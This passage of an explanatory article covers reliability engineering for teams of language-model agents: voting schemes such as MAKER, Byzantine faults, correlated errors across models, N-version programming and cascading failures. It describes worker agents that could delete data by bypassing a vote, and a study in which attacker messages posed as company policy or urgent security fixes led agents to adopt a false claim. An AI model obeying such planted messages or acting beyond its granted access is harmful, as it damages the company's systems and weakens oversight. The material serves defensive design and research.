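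MAKER gives every move to a separate agent. The agent receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it returns one move and the resulting position. The next agent starts from that move and position and needs no other history, so the context stays short even near the end.

To choose each move, MAKER asks for the same answer repeatedly until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Easy moves need few votes, and disputed ones automatically get more. Meyerson and colleagues calculate the chance of a correct decision for the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to a single rival:

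*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

Every series of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead has a mirror image, with right and wrong votes swapped, that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original series has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so if each vote is right with probability *p*, the original is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as probable as its mirror image. Since this holds for every such series, the odds that the right answer wins are also (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ to 1.

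When each vote is 99% accurate, each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds that the winning answer is correct by 99. A required lead of *k* = 3 votes gives odds of 99³, or about 970,000 to 1, but the chance of making no error over 1,048,575 moves is still only about 34%. With *k* = 4, the odds are 96 million to 1, and the whole puzzle is solved without error 99% of the time. This takes about a third more computing, since a move needs 4.1 votes on average instead of 3.1. The necessary *k* grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a chain a thousand times longer needs a lead only one or two votes larger.

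The small steps are essential. If each agent made 1,000 moves and the system voted on the whole sequence, almost every reply would contain an error, and two replies would rarely match. With *p* = 0.99 and the same *k*, voting on whole sequences would cost about 23,000 times as much as voting on single moves, according to the paper's cost formula.

MAKER also discards suspect replies before counting votes. In the experiment, it rejected any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked again. Replies of ordinary length had an error rate on the order of one in 1,000, but the rate rose to roughly one in ten beyond about 700 tokens. Long replies were rare, so discarding them barely changed average accuracy. The main benefit was to reduce the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, since voting is at risk of choosing the wrong move in those cases.

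#### The 20-disk run

Meyerson and colleagues first estimated several models' accuracy and cost on a sample of moves. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, and set *k* = 3. The system then made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The only figure found for the total cost is an estimate of about $3,500 in kenhuangus's blog post *Cracking the Million-Step Problem with Multi-Agent AI System*, which gets the model's name wrong.

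Most moves needed only the first three votes, but move 10,241 took 18. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the samples that the paper prints, both competing wrong answers came from reading one of these lists from the wrong end. The right answer eventually won, and further sampling confirmed its lead. The formula assumes that every move is equally easy, but this one was plainly harder. If a move's accuracy fell to 40% with a single rival answer, raising the required lead, *k*, from three to four would cut the chance of selecting the right answer from 23% to 16%.

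The evidence that errors are independent is also weaker than it looks. The researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. At an error rate of one in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors, so the test could rule out a large overlap but not a small one. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a similar design, assumes that different random seeds make errors independent.

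The puzzle also suits the method in other ways. People had already defined the steps, and the prompt contained the strategy, so the run tested whether agents could follow a plan, not whether they could make one. Software can compare the votes because two votes for the same move match exactly. Nothing irreversible happens before the vote is over. The paper acknowledges that a few lines of ordinary code would solve the puzzle, but its purpose was to study long chains of model calls.

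Repairing the online shop has few of these features. Nobody can list the steps before worker 17 has read the log. "The disk is full" and "old temporary files have used up the space" are the same diagnosis in different words, so another model would have to judge whether two votes agree, and that model could be wrong. A repair step also changes the server, so the workers can vote on a proposed command but can't each try it.

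Meyerson and colleagues used multiplication as a first step towards less regular tasks. Agents proposed ways to split a problem and voted on both the splits and the answers. As the number of votes rose, the system reached a perfect score on products of two five-digit numbers and the 95% target on six-digit ones. However, software can compare answers to multiplication problems exactly, and it is not yet clear which practical jobs can be divided this cleanly.

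### When participants send conflicting messages

In MAKER, one program counts the votes and every voter sees the same position. A group of workers without a trusted controller lacks both safeguards. A faulty worker can send "yes" to one worker and "no" to another, so that two honest workers count different votes and reach different decisions.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, presented this problem as a story about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. "Byzantine" has become the usual word for a fault in which a participant may send anything to anyone. In their version, a commander sends an order to the others. A solution must ensure that all loyal participants follow the same order, and that this is the commander's order if the commander is loyal.

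Three participants cannot reliably agree on the controller's order if one of them is faulty. Suppose the controller must tell workers 17 and 41 whether to switch to a backup database, and they must either both switch or both wait. Worker 17 receives the order to switch, but worker 41 reports being told to wait. Worker 41 may be lying, in which case worker 17 must obey the sound controller and switch. Or the controller may be faulty and have sent them different orders. Worker 17 receives the same messages in both cases, so it must switch in both. By the same reasoning, worker 41 must wait whenever the controller tells it to wait. So if a faulty controller sends them different orders, worker 17 switches while worker 41 waits, and they fail to agree.

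Adding a fourth participant solves the problem. The controller sends its order to three workers, each worker passes on what it received to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three values it has. If one worker lies, the two sound workers still each have two correct values. If instead the controller is faulty and sends three different orders, the three sound workers exchange them honestly, so they all have the same three values and make the same choice. When there is no majority, they follow an order fixed in advance, such as "wait".

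In general, tolerating *f* faulty participants takes at least 3*f* + 1 in total. Suppose a method worked with only 3*f*. Three computers could then each simulate a third of the participants. One faulty computer would corrupt at most *f* of them, so the method would still work, and the three computers would have solved the case already proved impossible. A plain majority vote with a trusted counter needs only 2*f* + 1 voters to outvote *f* wrong ones, so doing without the trusted counter requires *f* more participants. It also requires many more messages. Lamport and colleagues' method takes 9 messages for four participants with one fault, and 156 for seven with two.

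The result assumes that each message arrives unaltered, that the recipient knows who sent it, and that a participant can tell when an expected message is missing. If participants can also sign messages with unforgeable signatures, the 3*f* + 1 requirement no longer applies, and three participants can cope with one traitor. Worker 41 would then have to show worker 17 the controller's signature on the order to wait. If it could, both workers would hold two contradictory orders signed by the controller and would know that the controller was faulty. Software can sign messages with little computation, so this is the more practical option for a company that runs its own agents.

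A signature proves who sent a message, but neither a signature nor agreement among the workers proves that the message is true. If the monitoring software wrongly reports that the database has failed, all the workers can agree to switch when there is no need. Workers can also disagree when none of them is faulty. Lamport and colleagues give the example of two processors that read a clock just as it advances and see different times. Similarly, workers who read a server's log a minute apart may vote differently because they have seen different evidence. The controller should therefore copy the log once and give that copy to every voter.

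### One success is enough, and so is one harmful act

With several attempts at a job, one good worker is enough. Harm often works the same way: one worker that deletes the customer database has deleted it, whatever the others do. If each of *n* workers has a probability *q* of a harmful act and can act without a vote, the chance of at least one such act is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The formula for several attempts also gives the chance that at least one worker causes harm. A worker with a 0.1% chance of a harmful act looks safe, but with 100 such workers the chance of at least one harmful act is 9.5%, and with 1,000 it is 63%. To keep the total risk for 1,000 workers at 1%, the company would need each worker to have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm.

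In the next table, each worker is right 90% of the time. The last column applies when every worker acts on its own answer.

| Workers | At least one is right | The majority is right | At least one is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 97.2% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 99.1% | 41.0% |
| 9 | over 99.999% | 99.9% | 61.3% |

Adding workers makes the system more reliable in the middle columns but more dangerous in the last one. If workers tend to fail together, harmful acts occur on fewer nights, but many occur at once when they do. The chance that an order to stop fails has the same form as the harm formula, because a single worker that misses the order can still act.

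A vote before each action reverses the effect. Suppose an action needs approval from two of three workers, and each has a 0.1% chance of wrongly approving a harmful one. The chance that a harmful action goes through is then about three in a million. Over 1,000 decisions, that comes to 0.3%, compared with 63% if one worker decided alone. The company pays for three judgements per action.

The number of votes required can depend on how much harm an error would do. Suppose each of five workers independently approves a necessary deletion 90% of the time and a harmful one 10% of the time. If a majority decides, 99.1% of necessary deletions go ahead, and so do 0.9% of harmful ones. If all five must agree, only one harmful deletion in 100,000 goes ahead, but 41% of necessary ones are blocked. Requiring unanimity is therefore reasonable for deleting customer data, but it would block far too many necessary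 restarts of a web server.

The vote protects the server only if no worker can get around it. If worker 17 has the password that permits deletion, it can delete the folder without a vote, so the company has to keep that password in the program that counts the votes.

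## Why redundant agents fail together

The formulas for spares, repeated attempts and votes assume that failures are independent. But copies of one agent are prone to common-cause failures, because an input that makes one copy fail will often make the others fail too.

### What the workers share

The 100 workers in the running example all use the same model, so they have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine a model's output. They also share a manual, tools and passwords, and perhaps a data centre. A fault in any of these can affect all 100 workers at once.

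| What the workers share | A failure that reaches all of them | A spare that would escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | Every worker misreads the same unusual log format | A program that reads the log by fixed rules, or a model that errs on other inputs |
| Instructions | The repair manual names the wrong folder | A worker with a separately written manual |
| Tools | The disk-space tool reports the wrong figure | A worker that measures disk space another way |
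| Credentials | The shared password expires at midnight | A worker with its own account |
| Hosts and model provider | The provider has an outage | A worker on another provider's model and another machine |
| Evidence | The log server loses an hour of records | A worker that tests the shop directly |

An outage or an expired password is easy to notice because the workers stop reporting, and the controller can then call an engineer. A misread log is more dangerous because all the workers finish on time and report the same wrong diagnosis.

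Redundant hardware is less likely to fail together because physical parts wear out at different times. Software doesn't wear out, but a fault in its design is present in every copy from the start. According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the value of extra versions therefore depends on how far design faults cause independent failures.

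### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often describe shared causes with the beta-factor model, which splits each worker's probability of failure, *q*, into two parts. A share β comes from causes that strike every worker at once. The remaining share, 1 − β, comes from causes that strike each worker separately. The chance that all *n* workers fail is then about

β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ.

Suppose three workers each fail 10% of the time, and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that makes all three fail at once. Shared causes then make all three fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, and separate causes add 0.09³, or about 0.07%. All three therefore fail together about 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.1% if their failures were independent.

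Adding workers shrinks only the second term. If ten workers failed independently, the risk would be one in ten billion, but under the model it is still 1%. To get below that, the company has to improve the workers or reduce what they share.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause makes every worker fail, whereas a bad line in the manual may affect only the 30 workers who reach that page. It also requires a value for β. Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from maintenance records, but few companies have comparable records for language-model agents.

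### The effective number of voters

For votes, a common measure is the number of independent voters that a correlated group is worth. Score each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let *v* be the variance of one score and *r* the correlation between the scores of any two voters. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds up the variances and covariances and finds that the average of *n* votes has variance

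*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent votes has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With an error correlation of 0.1, 100 voters count as 100/10.9, or about nine, independent voters. This number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is ten here. *Odds Law* (2026) notes that even a thousand voters would count as about ten. Survey statisticians use the same correction when they interview several people from one village, whose answers tend to be similar. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula is exact for raw errors only if all voters have the same error variance.

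The effective number measures how much the vote share fluctuates, not how often the majority is wrong. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) illustrates the difference with a simple case in which all voters copy one common vote with probability *r* and otherwise vote independently. With 101 voters and *r* = 0.1, the effective number is about nine. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time, compared with 27% for nine independent voters. If each is right 90% of the time, the majority is wrong 1% of the time, compared with 0.09% for nine independent voters.

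The accuracy of a very large group depends on how badly shared causes mislead its members. *Odds Law* proves that as the group grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which a shared cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose an odd log format turns up on 2% of nights and misleads most workers. The majority vote of a huge group is then wrong on those nights. On all the others it is almost certainly right, even if a milder shared influence correlates the votes.

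### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer takes a vote among the programs' outputs. The method should be highly reliable if programs written independently also fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, using a specification that had been debugged in an earlier experiment, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared each program's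 241 outputs per input with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at their chosen significance level.

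Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. At least two considered only one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Some of the same faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them.

#### The dispute

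Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They blamed a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", called the testing inadequate, and argued that their own experiments at UCLA had produced different results.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they could find no test of independence in the experiments their critics cited. The critics had counted identical faults in the program text, but a vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input, which different faults can also cause. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had run the statistical test on 20 other programs and had also rejected independence.

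The critics had a better argument that two of three programs giving different wrong answers should not count as a failure, because no wrong majority forms and the disagreement is a warning. Knight and Leveson replied that a system meant to keep running has failed if it produces no answer. Each position makes sense for some systems. In the Airbus A310, two separately written programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if they differ by too much, because the crew can land without it. A railway signalling system around Gothenburg turned its lights red when its two programs disagreed.

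Voting also helped more than the dispute suggests. In the *Reply*, a single program fails 0.07% of the time on average, and a vote of three fails 0.004% of the time, or about 18 times less often. If the programs failed independently, their individual failure counts would imply an improvement of more than 600 times. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may work, but less well than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concluded that no experiment could justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail.

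#### A repeat with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave AI agents the same specification in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined five coding tools with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

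Changing the programming language made almost no difference. Shape of Code counted the inputs on which at least two programs in the same language failed, and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. So at least 416 of the 429 inputs must have caused two or more programs to fail in every language. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had thought their specification was not to blame, so either the agents had trouble with passages that the students understood, or the specification was less clear than its users believed.

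Even so, voting reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of possible groups of three never failed.

### Do different language models make different errors?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They used one data set with 71 models and 14,042 questions, and another with 349 models and 12,032 questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first data set, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

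Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. Pairs of accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Comparing the two models' answers would therefore have revealed almost none of the errors on those questions.

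Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Goel and colleagues' measure therefore takes the observed agreement *c*, which also reflects the probabilities that models give to each answer, and the agreement *e* expected by chance, and calculates

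(*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

The result is 0 for models that agree no more than chance and 1 for complete agreement. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the rise, and the cause is still unknown. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier and mostly multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how often today's agents make the same mistake during a long repair.

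#### Copies of one model

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) is closer to the controller's problem, since its models had to approve or reject something. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether evidence supported a claim, a mathematical solution was correct, a program worked, or an answer was true. Each model judged every item once with random variation switched off and three times with it on.

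Repeated votes by a single model were nearly identical. Li and Hai estimate a "latent" correlation, which is the correlation between the hidden scores they assume lie behind yes-or-no votes. For repeated votes by one model, the median was 1.00 and the mean 0.84, and a majority of three such votes was hardly better than one. For pairs of open models from different families, the average was about 0.6. The formula for the effective number needs the correlation between the errors themselves, so this figure can't be used in it. In Li and Hai's simplest statistical model, if each member of a committee is wrong 20% of the time and the latent correlation is 0.6, even an infinitely large committee is wrong 14% of the time.

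These results seem to contradict MAKER, a system that completed a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi by voting among repeated answers from one small model. The difference is probably in the kind of error. MAKER's model could follow the strategy but made occasional mistakes, which a second attempt rarely repeated. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it however many times the controller asks.

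#### Voting against the best member

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items each from three tests of inference, such as whether one sentence follows from another. On the main test, the average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with the roughly 94% expected if their errors had been independent.

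Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the effective number was also about two on a separate task of comparing pairs of answers, where the panel was much more accurate.

In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) found a similar pattern for questions about images, where 17 models from eight families counted as about three voters. On the 305 multiple-choice questions in the benchmark from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got the same question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

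| Test | Models | Vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, main inference test | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, second inference test | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, third inference test | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Bugaud, general image questions (weighted vote) | 17 | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Bugaud, compositional image questions (weighted vote) | 17 | 64.0% | 64.3% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

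The comparison favours the best member, because the researchers identified it from its score on the same questions, while a company has to choose its model beforehand. On Colombian law, the average model scored 74.6%, so the vote beat a randomly picked model by almost ten points on average.

Agents can have a small effective number without sharing errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models amounted to 1.6 independent evaluations, but that figure is calculated from the models' votes, not their errors. Five perfect models would count as one evaluation by that method because they would agree on every package.

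### Why agreement looks like confirmation

People reasonably take a conclusion more seriously when several others have reached it separately, but this habit misleads them when they read reports from similar agents. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that a shared failure looks exactly like corroboration, because every agent confidently reports the same result and none raises an alarm.

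The beta-factor model shows how much shared errors weaken the evidence from agreement. Suppose three workers answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong 10% of the time, and all three agree. If their errors are independent, about one such answer in 730 is wrong. If a tenth of each worker's errors are shared by all three, about one in 70 is wrong, but the controller sees the same three matching reports.

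The nine models on Kohli's panel gave unanimous answers to 319 of the 1,000 items in the main test. Kohli estimates that 99.99% of those answers would have been correct if the models had kept their accuracy but made errors independently. Only 90.9% were correct, and 29 were wrong.

Li and Hai show that complete agreement can be weaker evidence than a slightly divided vote when models' votes are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. For example, if a certain kind of faulty program fools every reviewer, while good programs usually draw one or two mistaken objections, the controller should be more suspicious of a unanimous approval than of an approval with one or two objections.

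The problem remains if the controller judges the workers' reports instead of counting them. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model as right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. A controller prone to the same errors as its workers will tend to accept those errors.

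### Which kinds of diversity help

#### Different model families

Using several models instead of copies of one removes some shared errors. In Li and Hai's data, it lowered the latent correlation from nearly 1 to about 0.6. Choosing models from different families brings a smaller further gain. In Bugaud's data, the correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. But after controlling for capability and task type, Li and Hai could no longer tell whether models from the same family shared more errors on bad items. On Colombian law, models grouped by ability more than by maker, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet.

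Better ways of combining votes recover little of the benefit that independent voters would provide. Standard methods of weighting votes closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's panels and independent voters, even when the weights drew on the right answers. Bugaud reduced the weight of large model families, so that five similar models could not outvote the rest, and gained 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. A trained program that scored each candidate answer gained 0.6 to 2.5 points.

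Using several providers protects much better against outages than against shared errors. Even if two companies' models make similar errors, one model usually keeps running when the other company's service goes down, unless both companies rent the same data centre.

#### Different information

Voting doesn't help when all the agents lack the evidence they need. Two of the ten hardest questions on Colombian law referred to a government resolution that the prompt did not contain, and another concerned a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. The benchmark paper recommends giving models the legal sources.

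If a controller gives every voter the same copy of a server's log, as the previous section recommended, that copy becomes a shared cause of failure. Workers need the same evidence when they have to settle on one action, but to check whether a diagnosis is true, the controller should send one worker to the log, another to the database and a third to the shop's web page.

#### Different methods and checks without AI

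Workers can also reach an answer in different ways. One might search for the cause of a fault while another tries to rule causes out. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) recommends examining the agents' reasoning, not just counting their conclusions, because a single well-supported argument may be right when the majority shares an error. But the auditor is also a language model, and may find the same bad argument convincing as the majority did.

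An ordinary program doesn't have that weakness. It can measure the free disk space, compare the date on a database copy with today's, or place a test order in the shop. Gradient Institute recommends such rule-based checks along with human review and models trained in substantially different ways. Humans aren't fully independent of one another either, but by Kohli's measure human annotators counted as 4.0 to 5.8 effective voters, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

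In the example where three workers all fail together 1.1% of the time, a test that catches nine in ten of those failures reduces the rate of undetected failures to about 0.1%. Adding a hundred workers of the same kind would only reduce it to 1%. But the test has to be based on something other than the workers' own instructions. If the specification gives the wrong price, a program that checks prices against the specification will approve it.

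### Setting the threshold from measured errors

Correlation also changes how many approvals the controller should require. With the previous section's five independent workers, who each wrongly approved 10% of harmful deletions, a unanimity rule let through 0.001% of them and a majority rule 0.9%. If all five workers share a tenth of their wrong approvals, those rates rise to about 1% and 1.6%. Unanimity then loses almost all its advantage over a majority rule but still blocks more than a third of the necessary deletions.

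Li and Hai tested whether using measured correlations helps choose better approval thresholds. They estimated each model's error rates and the correlations from the odd-numbered items, chose the number of approvals that should minimise losses, and applied it to the even-numbered items. Their loss score combines wrong approvals and wrong rejections, weighted by how much each matters.

| How the researchers set the threshold | Average loss |
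|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| From error rates and costs, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| From error rates, costs and measured correlations | 50.77 |

More than four fifths of the improvement came from weighting each kind of error by how bad it is. Accounting for correlations added less, although it changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. If a company makes only one change, it should therefore be to decide how much worse a wrong deletion is than a wrong refusal.

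The method needs items with known answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise uses a calibration set with trusted labels to measure which judges err together. New kinds of fault may produce new shared errors, and a threshold set using last year's faults does not protect against them.

### What diversity costs, and when voting still helps

The most capable models tend to make similar errors, so a company that wants different errors may have to accept weaker models. Suppose the best available model is right 90% of the time and two others are right 70% of the time. Even if all three err independently, their majority is right only 86.8% of the time, so the company would do better to use the best model alone. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this trade-off in a simulated job market. Employers hired the best candidates when they all used recent, accurate models, although those models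 agreed with one another more than randomly selected models did.

One of Bugaud's methods gave each family of models a single vote and then favoured the more accurate families. It improved results on two sets of image questions. On a third set, which required models to read text in pictures, it lowered results by 0.6 points because it reduced the influence of the family that read best.

A mixed team is also more work to run. The company in the running example would have to write and test instructions for each model, manage several suppliers, and protect several sets of credentials. Gradient Institute warns that diversity may somewhat reduce consistency and efficiency.

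Voting remains useful when nobody knows beforehand which model is best, since it usually beats picking one of the models at random. It also suits jobs where errors are mostly slips or where disagreement can trigger a safe stop. Where a reliable test exists, it is usually a better use of money than voting.

The company can use its own records to check whether its workers' errors are independent. Suppose it gives two workers 500 past faults with known causes, and each gets 50 wrong. If their errors are independent, they should both fail on about five of the same faults. If they both fail on 20, the error correlation is (0.04 − 0.01)/0.09, or one third. At that correlation, three workers are equivalent to 1.8 independent voters, five to 2.1 and a hundred to 2.9.

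## How one agent's failure spreads to others

Workers that share a model or a manual can all fail at once without affecting one another. A failure can also start in one worker and spread to others that would otherwise have done their jobs. This happens in three main ways. A worker may accept another's wrong output and build on it. The controller may shift work from failed workers onto the rest until they fail too. Or a worker may lose a service it needs, such as a database another worker keeps running.

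### How far a failure spreads

A simple model, the branching process, applies to all three. Suppose each failure causes *R* further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to *R* more, those lead to *R*², and so on. As long as *R* is below 1, the expected total, counting the first failure, is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*).

*R* is the number of agents that depend on a failed one, multiplied by the chance that each of them fails as a result. If every worker's output goes to eight others, each with a 10% chance of accepting a wrong output and passing it on, *R* is 0.8 and one error leads to an average total of five, including the first. If the chance rises to just under 12%, *R* is 0.95 and the average total is twenty.

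Outcomes vary widely around the average. If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the usual assumption when many agents each have a small chance of failing, 39% of initial failures at *R* = 0.95 cause no others. A company could therefore see many harmless incidents before a serious one, even if the system has not changed.

When *R* is above 1, a cascade can keep growing until it runs out of agents to affect. In a large group where failures strike at random, if *R* = 2, about 20% of cascades die out early and the others reach about 80% of the group. In the model, *R* depends only on how many healthy agents remain. In practice, it can also rise during a cascade, for example when each failure adds to the load on the surviving agents.

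### Wrong outputs that other agents accept

Worker 17 relied on worker 41's false claim that the database was up to date when it brought the shop back online with last year's prices, though it never repeated the claim. This kind of error stops spreading when it reaches an agent that doesn't use the claim, or that checks it against something other than the message, such as the date on the database copy. Reid and colleagues note that software mistakes surface quickly because programs can test the code, while early errors in long plans compound over every later step.

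Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed attempts at tasks by six multi-agent systems. The typical error entered 18% of the way through an attempt, and its visible effect came much later. In 72% of the failures, the record contained evidence against the error before the attempt ended, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the failures, but no response removed the error. Returning the agents to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 cases. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

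The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch errors in time. A second limitation is that a language model annotated the failures. As an outside check, the researchers compared 88 of its records with human labels of the decisive mistake. In 37, the model placed the failure's origin earlier than that mistake.

Agents can also weaken an error or correct it. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) measures this along a chain of agents with a ratio that is below one if the error shrinks and above one if it grows. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured each agent's effect. They ran the same task with and without a planted error and compared how much each agent's input and output changed. They then multiplied these responses along every path through the system and added the products. This is a more detailed version of the sum 1 + *R*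 + *R*² + …, with a separate figure for each link.

The method ranked conditions by how much it predicted the final output would change, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured one. A regression that predicted the final change directly reached 0.47. The method also identifies which agent to intervene on, and giving that agent retrieved evidence raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. The method predicts how much an answer will change, but not whether it will be wrong.

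### A false claim in six agent frameworks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false claim in teams of three or four agents and tracked it from message to message. They built the teams with six frameworks (software packages for connecting agents). They put the claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's standing instructions. They counted an agent as affected if its output repeated or relied on the claim, but not if the agent rejected it.

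The claim reached every agent in every run in five of the six frameworks, and an average of 89.2% of agents in the sixth, LangChain. When agents worked in a chain, the claim spread one agent at a time. When a central agent directed the others, it jumped to the whole team once the central agent adopted it. When all agents read one shared conversation, it reached nearly all of them within three steps.

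The teams included reviewers or quality checkers, but these agents failed to stop the claim. The set-up suggests some reasons, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. In the chains, the reviewer came last and read documents that already relied on the claim. In CrewAI, a framework with a central manager, the reviewer didn't read the other workers' messages directly.

In Xie and colleagues' model, a false claim is more likely to spread when several agents repeat it, because each one has a separate chance of convincing the next agent. If three agents repeat the claim and each has a 30% chance, the next agent adopts it with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, even though all three got it from the same source.

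The claim also spread further from a central agent than from an ordinary worker. The researchers tested both starting points in two frameworks that use a central agent. The claim affected 100% of the team when planted in the central agent, but only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when planted in a worker. An error in the controller's instructions is therefore much more likely to spread than the same error in one worker's report.

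The 100% result applies to a claim that arrived as an official instruction, which agents have good reason to follow. Xie and colleagues also tested claims that an attacker inserted as ordinary messages, and found that agents' acceptance depended heavily on how official the claims looked. A bare claim corrupted the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in almost every setting. When the attacker presented it as company policy or an urgent security fix, the rate was 77% to 100% in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in CrewAI.

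#### When the claim multiplies

Xie and colleagues' model gives a condition for early growth. Let β be the chance that an agent adopts the claim from one affected neighbour in a round, and δ the chance that an affected agent drops it. The number of affected agents grows at first if

βρ(*A*) > δ,

where ρ(*A*), the spectral radius, measures how quickly something multiplies if it passes along every link. The ratio βρ(*A*)/δ plays the part of *R*. With two-way links, ρ(*A*) is √*n* for a hub with *n* workers and *n* − 1 for *n* peers that all read one another.

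If agents drop a false claim 20% of the time in each round, the claim spreads when β, the chance per round that an agent passes it to a given neighbour, exceeds 20% divided by ρ(*A*), the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix. With 100 workers connected only to a hub, ρ(*A*) is 10, so the threshold is 2%. With 100 agents all connected to each other, ρ(*A*) is 99 and the threshold is about 0.2%. In both kinds of network, ρ(*A*) grows with team size, so the agents in a larger team must be more sceptical for the team to stay equally safe.

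The condition tests whether a claim will multiply, but a claim can reach every agent without multiplying. In a one-way chain, ρ(*A*) is zero because nothing returns to an earlier agent, so the claim should never multiply. It still reached nearly every agent in the two chain frameworks by moving down the line once. Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

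The evidence for the model is modest. The researchers tested it by having five agents pass on a meaningless codeword, and adjusted two numbers to fit four rounds of data for each arrangement. The curves matched the data well, but matching so few points isn't a demanding test.

#### The remedy and its results

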